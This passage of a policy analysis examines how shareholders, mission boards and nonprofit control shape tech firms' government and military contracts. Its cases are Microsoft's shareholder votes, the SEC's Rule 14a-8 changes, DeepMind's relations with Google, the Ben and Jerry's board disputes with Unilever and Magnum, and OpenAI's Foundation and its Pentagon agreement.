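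Ekō, an advocacy group, campaigned for the proposal. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), campaigned against it, saying it was part of the movement to boycott Israel. ADL (2025) argued that the proposal would stigmatize lawful business with Israel and expose Microsoft to legal and financial risks. The two main *proxy advisers*, firms that advise investment funds on how to vote, also disagreed. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) supported the proposal, and Glass Lewis opposed it. GeekWire called ISS's support rare for a first-time proposal.

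Shareholders rejected all six outside proposals on December 5, 2025. These are the results for five of them, from Microsoft:

| Subject of the report requested | Votes in favor |
|---|---|
| Data centers in countries with serious human rights problems | 27.48% |
| Human rights checks on customers | 26.34% |
| Oversight of data used for AI | 13.36% |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.75% |
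| Religious and political bias in generative AI | 0.69% |

Microsoft counts only votes for and against, leaving out abstentions and shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. Investors holding 1.34 billion shares voted for the report on customers. They must have included large funds, because the filers' own shares would have been a tiny part of that total.

ADL (2025) welcomed the proposal's defeat but warned of growing support for anti-Israel campaigns among shareholders. The 26% vote in favor was more than enough for the filers to try again. The subject was not new to Microsoft's board. A year earlier, investors had rejected proposals on human rights and on military uses of the company's technology, as GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business* reported.

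In June 2026 Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which listed shareholders, employees and the public among those who had raised concerns. The company promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, check periodically whether a customer's work had changed, and set clearer rules for employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. It also disclosed that it had approved some Israeli requests for emergency help after the October 2023 attack and denied others.

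These changes are useful because a company that cannot read its customers' data is best placed to ask about their plans before signing a contract. But Microsoft set no deadlines. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel’s military use* pointed out that nobody had examined the stored data. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticized Microsoft for not saying whether the surveillance helped the military choose targets.

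The filers have returned with a broader proposal, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group. It also covers ICE and cites reports that the agency was using Microsoft's cloud in its immigration crackdown. Microsoft says it does not believe ICE uses its cloud for mass surveillance. The 56 filers hold more than $300 million of stock, nearly four times the previous year's group's holdings.

Microsoft shareholders will vote on December 8, 2026, according to the company's *Annual Meeting* (2026). ISS, which previously sided with the filers, now advises voting against the two proposals related to Israel, as does Glass Lewis, according to an ADL press release carried by Targeted News Service. If the proposal on customers gets less than 15% of the vote, the current rule would let Microsoft keep it off the ballot in 2027.

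### The SEC steps back

That rule may not last. A company that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask the SEC's staff for a letter saying they would not object. In November 2025 the SEC announced that it would stop giving substantive answers to most of these requests until the end of September 2026. It cited limited resources and its existing guidance, according to Baker Botts' *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals*. Companies still had to notify the filer and the SEC at least 80 days before publishing the final proxy statement, but suing became the main way for a filer to fight an exclusion.

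On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has kept states and companies from developing their own rules. State law and each company's own documents would then determine whether a proposal goes on the ballot. Delaware, where Amazon is incorporated, has no equivalent rule in its statute. Texas already lets listed companies there require a filer to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares.

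As You Sow (2026), which files proposals on behalf of investors, condemned the plan as the end of 83 years of federal protection. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has replied to such fears by saying that the season without staff rulings had not caused the chaos many people expected (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*).

The number of environmental and social proposals that reached a ballot fell 47% between 2025 and 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026) reports from the same data that average support for all shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%. The average may have risen only because weaker proposals had disappeared. Microsoft's 26% was slightly below that average,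 so it looks like an ordinary result rather than a shareholder revolt.

Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 whatever the SEC does, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has filed similar requests at Procter & Gamble and Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). The nuns also want to keep this right, though they want very different things from Microsoft than the conservatives do.

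### How much the votes matter

Investors have not forced Amazon or Microsoft, by vote or otherwise, to refuse a government contract or to accept one it had refused. The largest funds own shares in nearly every listed company and rarely want to manage any one of them. Even at Amazon in 2019, when the product was controversial and its sales brought in little money, almost no shareholders voted to stop them.

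Still, the timing of two episodes at Microsoft suggests that a proposal can lead to changes in procedure without coming close to a majority. Microsoft announced its new human rights checks while the proposal about them was pending, and it settled with the National Legal and Policy Center rather than face another proposal. Neither episode proves that investors were the cause, since employees and reporters were pressing Microsoft about Israel at the same time.

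Opposing campaigns probably also push a board toward the middle. Ignoring the surveillance report would have strengthened the filers' case, while dropping the Israeli military entirely would have given the ADL a much better one. Microsoft instead disabled certain services under terms that apply to every customer and continued the rest of the work, which was the course least likely to anger either side and may also have been what Smith thought was right.

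Scattered shareholders can also replace directors, which gives them more power than proposals do. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02% of Exxon Mobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board after persuading the largest index funds that Exxon's strategy was losing them money. Outside investors can also care about government customers. At Palantir, which sells data software to armies and to ICE, 56% of the votes not held by insiders supported a human rights assessment in 2026, according to one of the Microsoft filers. An investor who wanted a lab to accept a Pentagon contract it had refused, or to give up one it had signed, could try the same approach as Engine No. 1. The campaign would be expensive, and it would have to persuade index funds that the board's decision was bad for the value of their shares.

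## Independent mission boards inside a listed parent: DeepMind and Ben and Jerry's

When founders sell a whole company, the buyer gets all the votes and can replace any director who refuses a contract it wants. Some founders therefore ask for a *mission board*, a separate body inside the company that keeps authority over ethical questions while the parent company runs the business. DeepMind's founders asked Google for something like this in 2014. Ben and Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, had negotiated a much more detailed version with the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000, and its independent directors have gone to court twice to defend it.

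### What Google promised DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* repeated a report that Google would set up an ethics board as part of the deal, to make sure it did not abuse the technology. Time magazine later reported that DeepMind's leaders had also got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

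The companies never published the contract, so outsiders do not know whether the military promise was a clause in it or only an assurance. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 feature in the Economist's magazine 1843, reported that the companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. According to an unnamed source, the agreement gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human mind can) that DeepMind built. DeepMind's three founders reportedly sat on the board.

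If that account is right, the agreement protected the founders' most distant goal, general intelligence, but barely covered the software DeepMind would build along the way. Such software can be useful to a defense ministry even if it falls well short of general intelligence.

Enforcement was also a problem. DeepMind could hardly sue Google, which owned it. The former shareholders might have had a claim if the military promise was in the sale contract, but Google had already paid them, and the founders now worked for Google. Employees and the public had no contract to rely on.

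DeepMind's health unit showed how easily such a promise could weaken. The lab had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent. Google then took over the unit, including an app that handled the records of British hospital patients, as MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* reported. DeepMind said the hospitals would keep control of the data, which may well have been true, but the unit was no longer separate from Google.

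### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for a stronger arrangement. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofits use among the options. The two sides also discussed a board that would combine outsiders with people from DeepMind and Google. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

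In April 2021, Google ended talks about giving DeepMind more independence. It was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from the research, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. A nonprofit structure might have left Alphabet's shareholders paying for technology they did not control. The founders had little to bargain with except the threat to resign, because they had already sold their shares. Singh reported that an ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on.

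In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking it to end its ties with military organizations. Time reported that they wanted DeepMind to investigate whether armed forces were using its technology through Google's cloud, cut off any that were, and create a new body to prevent such use in future. In effect, they were asking for the kind of oversight the founders had tried to secure ten years earlier. By August management had met none of these demands.

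Google has since dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons and signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, says Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen, and calls the outcome a cautionary tale. Without seeing the sale contract, outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a legal obligation or only a promise. No one is known to have sued.

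DeepMind still has some freedom to choose its research projects, but that does not give it a say over who buys the resulting models. After a reshuffle in 2026, several engineers told Fortune they feared that losing Hassabis meant the end of the "firewall" between the lab and its parent. Google disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

### What Unilever signed in 2000

Unilever's offer valued Ben and Jerry's at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The ice cream maker had made $13.5 million in operating income the year before. Page and Katz (2012) dispute the popular story that the law forced its directors to sell to the highest bidder. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, said they would have preferred to stay independent.

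They did get an unusual contract, which Cohen (2022) filed in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*. The contract created an eleven-member board with seven independent directors, known as Class I. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, would own all the shares but had to elect the people the Class I directors nominated. It could remove a Class I director only if most of the Class I directors asked it to in writing. Unilever chose one director, and the chief executive also had a seat.

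The contract divided decisions between the board and the parent:

| Subject | Who decides under the 2000 agreement |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board can block anything it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it cannot agree with the board |
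| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

Unilever also agreed that Ben and Jerry's would give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, a minimum that would rise with prices and sales. The obligation had no end date, but after ten years it applied only while the main recipient, the Ben and Jerry's Foundation, remained "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever.

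The weakest part of the contract was the list of people who could enforce it, which named nobody for the clauses on the social mission and the brand. Two directors, acting together, could enforce certain promises, including those on jobs, wages, operations in Vermont and a $5 million fund for socially minded businesses. Individual directors could go to court over the rules on removing and appointing directors. These rights were narrower than Food Online (2000) suggested when it reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement.

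Few people seem to have worried about this at the time. Unilever's chief counsel said the board was "not going away" and that Unilever could not "run out the clock", according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the independent directors. The brief, which gives their side of the dispute, says the board used its powers successfully for two decades, keeping a Vermont factory open and resisting cheaper ingredients.

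### Ice cream in the West Bank

In July 2021 Ben and Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Unilever said at first that it recognized the board's right to make decisions about the social mission.

Some of Unilever's investors objected. New York State's pension fund decided to sell about $111 million of Unilever shares, and Arizona and New Jersey also moved to divest. New York's stake was less than a thousandth of Unilever's market value, so the sales did little harm, but they made Ben and Jerry's a political problem for the whole company. Other shareholders sued Unilever for failing to disclose the resolution passed by Ben and Jerry's board. A federal judge dismissed the case because the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Unilever knowingly or recklessly misled them, according to Law360's *Investor Suit Over Subsidiary’s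 Resolution To Boycott Israel Is Dismissed* (2023).

In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to Avi Zinger, who already made and distributed the ice cream there. The sale let him keep selling it in the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors had not agreed to the sale and voted to sue Unilever, Van Voris (2022) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s independent board votes to sue parent Unilever*.

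The directors relied on the clauses that gave them primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand, while Unilever relied on its responsibility for finance and operations. Each had a reasonable case, because the transaction was both a moral decision about where to sell and a commercial decision to dispose of a business. The directors could also cite a clause that mentioned licensing and trademarks, but it let them block actions "by the CEO", and Unilever had made this sale.

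In August 2022 Judge Andrew Carter refused to suspend the sale because Ben and Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause such harm, but this was not enough to win an injunction. The two sides settled that December, before any court had decided who was right, and Zinger kept the business.

In return, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, including over public statements on the social mission. It also agreed to give $5 million to groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $20 million over at least ten years to a company that supports Palestinian farmers. A determined mission board could therefore make its parent pay for overruling it, even though it could not reverse the sale.

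### Gaza, Trump and the chief executive

The settlement held for about a year. In December 2023 the board and the company's managers proposed a statement calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. Fortune (2024) reported that the independent directors sued again in November 2024, saying Unilever had blocked that statement and three others. They also accused Unilever of threatening to dismantle the board and sue its members individually.

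Ben and Jerry's directors say that in January 2025 Unilever barred a post planned for Donald Trump's inauguration because it mentioned him by name. The post was about the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change. Unilever denies censoring Ben and Jerry's. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who joined Unilever's board in 2022, told the Financial Times that the brand's job was "to sell ice cream, not to make political statements".

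Unilever had more direct ways to pressure the company than stopping posts. Ben and Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, had worked there for more than thirty years and had cooperated with the board. The directors allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream division, told him to "fix your board" or lose his job. They say Stever's performance review criticized him for giving in to the board's demands.

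The directors allege that in March 2025 Unilever told the board it would replace Stever within days and gave them four days to respond. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. The directors relied on the clause requiring Unilever to consult them in good faith. Even if they had won completely on that point, they would probably only have delayed his departure, because Unilever could have consulted them properly and then dismissed him.

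The parent also had influence over the foundation's funding. The foundation says it received more than $68 million over 24 years without an audit, until the directors expanded their lawsuit. Unilever then demanded an audit and held back most of a payment due in May 2025. Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, reports that by July 2026 the foundation was warning that its operations were at risk, while Ben & Jerry's new owner said it was "firmly committed" to the funding.

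Greenfield resigned from the company in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the brand's independence, which the merger agreement had protected for more than twenty years, was gone.

### A new owner and new rules

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026) reported that Magnum is separately listed, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and that Unilever kept 19.9% of its shares. Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's special governance would "not change as a result of the Demerger".

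Within days Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve on the Ben and Jerry's board. One was a nine-year limit that counted years already served. It disqualified three directors, including Mittal, who had joined in 2008. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had ties to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

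The directors relied on the sentence in the merger agreement that forbids the parent to remove them unless most of their own class asks for it. Magnum argued that as the owner it had lawfully changed the bylaws, and that the new rules made directors ineligible rather than removing them. The directors replied that this amounted to removal. They have the better argument on the ordinary meaning of the words, because a ban on removing directors protects very little if the parent can disqualify anyone by changing the rules.

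Magnum also accuses Mittal of misconduct, describing her as "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Unilever for defamation, alleging that it tried to intimidate her into leaving. If Magnum is right about her conduct, the case also shows a weakness of self-selecting boards, because under the merger agreement only Mittal's fellow independent directors could have asked for her removal.

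### Who may sue for a company its parent owns?

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims against Unilever and Magnum, and part of an eighth, mainly because the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben and Jerry's. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes him as writing that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively", and they did not include suing for the company. He did not decide whether Unilever had wrongly silenced the brand.

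The directors had argued that this reading would make their authority illusory, because only Unilever could then enforce Unilever's promises. Castel acknowledged a "tension" between the clauses that gave the board authority and those that limited its right to sue. But the agreement's drafters had named who could enforce the promises on jobs and wages, so it was hard to argue that they had merely forgotten to do the same for the social mission.

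A derivative suit offered no way around this, because the only shareholder of Ben and Jerry's was its parent.

The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments due under the 2022 settlement (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The disputed payments include $2.5 million for Ben and Jerry's and $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. The claims that survived in full concern specific sums of money, so they are much easier to enforce than a duty to respect a mission.

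Ten days after the ruling, Mirza (2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*) reported that the company had added three independent directors with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech. The former directors had challenged Magnum's plan to appoint new members because the 2000 agreement lets Class I directors choose their own successors. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*) that the question was whether the company would keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with".

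### What a mission board would need at an AI lab

Ben and Jerry's had far stronger enforceable rights than DeepMind. It had a signed contract with named powers, which secured at least a settlement in 2022. But the contract did not settle what should happen when a decision was both ethical and commercial. A Pentagon contract would raise the same problem at an AI lab, because the mission board would treat it as an ethical question and the parent would treat it as a sale. The lab's agreement with its parent would have to list the decisions that need the board's consent, such as any contract with an armed force or any change to the lab's usage limits, and bar the parent from making them alone.

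Both companies were vulnerable because their parents controlled the money and the chief executive's job. Google paid DeepMind's losses, Unilever had the final say on Ben and Jerry's budget, and both parents could replace the person running the business. A mission board that depends on a chief executive to carry out its decisions needs at least a veto over the chief executive's dismissal, and preferably some income that the parent cannot withhold. An AI lab would find that income especially hard to secure because computing power is so expensive.

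The right to sue is easier to provide. The 2000 agreement let any independent director enforce the promises on wages and jobs, with Unilever paying the legal fees, and it could have done the same for the mission clauses. DeepMind's staff and founders have no known right like this. A board with this right would still need quick access to a court. Zinger took over Ben and Jerry's Israeli business while the lawyers were still arguing.

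A buyer has good reasons to resist an independent mission board. It would be paying for a company while other people decided which customers the company could serve, and its own shareholders would bear the losses from any boycott or government retaliation. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers were asking whether the Ben and Jerry's structure had ever been designed to last. It lasted about twenty years, but started to fail once the board made a decision that angered the parent's investors.

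Founders could get firmer protection if the parent did not own all the shares. If an independent trust had held a class of Ben and Jerry's stock with the right to elect the seven directors, Magnum would have found it much harder to replace them by rewriting the bylaws, and the trust could have sued as a shareholder. Founders can also put the mission body above the company instead of inside it, as OpenAI did with its nonprofit parent.

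## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the board

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. The foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, but the other shareholders have no say in who joins the board. DeepMind's ethics board and Ben and Jerry's independent directors never had this much power, because their parent companies could replace the people running the business. Yet OpenAI dropped its ban on military work in January 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. There is no public evidence that the foundation played a part in either decision.

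### From charity to capped profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so no outsider could vote them out or buy control.

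Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake, with capped returns for both. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

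Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and a reported $10 billion in 2023. Daily Journal reports that Musk, who had left the board in 2018, later claimed in court that the second investment made OpenAI remove the profit cap. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy groups, attributes the removal to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The four said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and no shareholder could vote them out for it. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take him back.

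The directors lost because other people controlled things the company needed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. If they had left, OpenAI would still have had its models and contracts but hardly anyone to work on them.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. It had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. But it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to its technology, so employees who left could expect to do similar work on the same computers.

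Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would probably have collapsed if Altman and most of the staff had left. The letter doesn't show how many employees signed for the money and how many out of loyalty or anger.

The directors made their position worse by giving the staff almost no explanation and going through two interim chief executives in three days. One of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, changed his mind and signed the employees' letter. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo kept his board seat when Altman returned. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

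The same review found that the dispute was not about the safety of OpenAI's products, and nobody has suggested that it was about a government contract. The dispute is therefore better evidence about a board's power than about its ethics. A board that turned down a contract would ask much less of its staff, who could keep working under the same chief executive. But if the chief executive signed the contract anyway, the directors would have to resort to dismissal, which failed in 2023. They would have a better chance if they had a successor ready, a reason they could state publicly, and employees who also opposed the contract, as thousands of Google employees opposed Project Maven.

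### What the attorneys general secured

In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a more conventional company, and its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review that October and worked on it with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. Both had leverage because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

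Under pressure from the two of them, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26% of its shares and Microsoft about 27%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft. Microsoft's leverage is therefore probably weaker than in 2023, but still considerable.

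The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms in most detail. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but its holders have almost no votes.) As long as the Foundation keeps these shares, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum describes only the appointment power as "sole", so other shareholders may share the power to remove. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets, and in most cases to create new shares that vote on directors.

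The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A separate contract, which OpenAI has not published, is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot be a member of it.

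The company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", whereas an ordinary PBC's directors have to balance such interests. If delaying a risky model would cost $1 billion in sales, an ordinary PBC's board could count that loss as a reason to release the model, but OpenAI's board may not.

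The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or moving either headquarters out of California. His office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the change. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither official has a veto, but the notice gives them time to go to court. OpenAI does not have to notify either of them about a government contract.

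In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It considered the mission-only rule the most important concession.

### Is a military contract a safety issue?

Neither attorney general's terms mention military work, so the answer depends on what "safety and security" covers. The phrase can fairly be read broadly, because the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and putting a model on a classified network is a deployment. The company also has to follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. The Charter commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and mass surveillance could do both.

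On a narrower reading, safety and security means keeping models from misbehaving, helping criminals or being stolen. Working for an army would then be a decision about which customers to serve, so directors could consider the revenue, as at any other PBC. The committee would check only that the model was safe to install.

OpenAI has not explained publicly which reading it uses. The wording seems to fit a middle reading, in which signing a contract is a commercial decision but the usage limits and technical safeguards in it are safety decisions. That would be awkward, because a supplier negotiates the limits and the price together. Directors would have to ignore the revenue when considering a ban on surveillance, then take it into account when voting on the whole deal.

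Even the broad reading would not forbid military contracts, because the rule restricts only the directors' reasons for a decision. They could approve a contract if they sincerely concluded that humanity is better off when democracies have well-equipped armies, but they could not accept a weaker ban on surveillance because the customer pays well. A board would probably not record that motive in its minutes, so an attorney general would find it hard to prove.

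### From a ban to "all lawful purposes"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. Like Google's pledge on weapons, this ban was only a policy on a website. OpenAI deleted the phrase that month but still banned using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, citing cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

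OpenAI signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon in 2025 but did not take on classified work at first, because it did not think its safeguards were ready, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It reached an agreement on classified work on February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware called the conditions "functionally identical" to those the Pentagon had just rejected from Anthropic, and noted that OpenAI and the Pentagon were not thought to have signed a formal contract yet.

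The wording OpenAI has published does not support that description very well. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", and the contract's limits differ from the red lines OpenAI announced alongside it:

| OpenAI's red line | What the published contract terms rule out |
|---|---|
| Directing autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
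| Mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and, since March 2, intentional domestic surveillance of them |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

The contract forbids less than the red line does on weapons and automated decisions. If Pentagon policy stopped requiring human control of some weapon, this clause might no longer cover it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. That argument is strongest for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because the contract cites the directive by its January 2023 date, whereas the general phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date.

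OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models, which run only in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This is a good argument for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but it is less convincing for software in a data center that selects targets and sends them to weapons elsewhere.

Within days, the March 2 amendment changed the surveillance terms to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. It covers the deliberate tracking of even one person, and in that respect goes further than OpenAI's own red line on mass surveillance. OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance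 is in OpenAI's summary of the changes but not in the clauses it quoted.

OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to discover the breach. On a classified network, it depends on its filters and security-cleared staff to do that.

OpenAI presented the deal partly as an attempt to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms, and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned over the deal in March. She said the company had announced it before defining the guardrails, which she considered mainly a governance problem.

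### The Foundation's part

OpenAI's account of the agreement describes the work of its engineers and safety researchers but does not mention the Foundation, the board or the safety committee. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed or influenced the contract. The directors may have discussed it privately, but a deal negotiated in a few days would have left a committee of part-time directors very little time to review it.

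The committee does use its powers over new models. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two releases and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. This is evidence that a mission body can slow a commercial product, but it shows little about contracts, because the power to halt a release is of little use when a customer wants a model that the committee has already approved for everyone else.

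It is also not clear that the committee would want to refuse military work. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, joined the board and the committee in 2024. His experience would help the committee judge how intelligence agencies might use a model, though critics of the Pentagon deal might have preferred someone more skeptical of those agencies.

A bigger weakness is that the same people sit on both boards. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. If the company's board approved a contract that went against the mission, nearly everyone with the power to remove its directors would be a director who sat on that board. The attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, but in September, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one. The two directors it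 added that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, each joined both boards at the same time, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony partly counters this, since delaying a release does impose something on the company. But at the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave Weissman's view some support by describing the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company, though the Foundation had hired people to give money away.

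Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. OpenAI rejected similar criticism from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

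### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that it had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed (Fortune, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

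The trial did produce evidence, including testimony from Kolter and Taylor. A coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups used it to ask Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition also wanted him to investigate alleged conflicts of interest and OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras.

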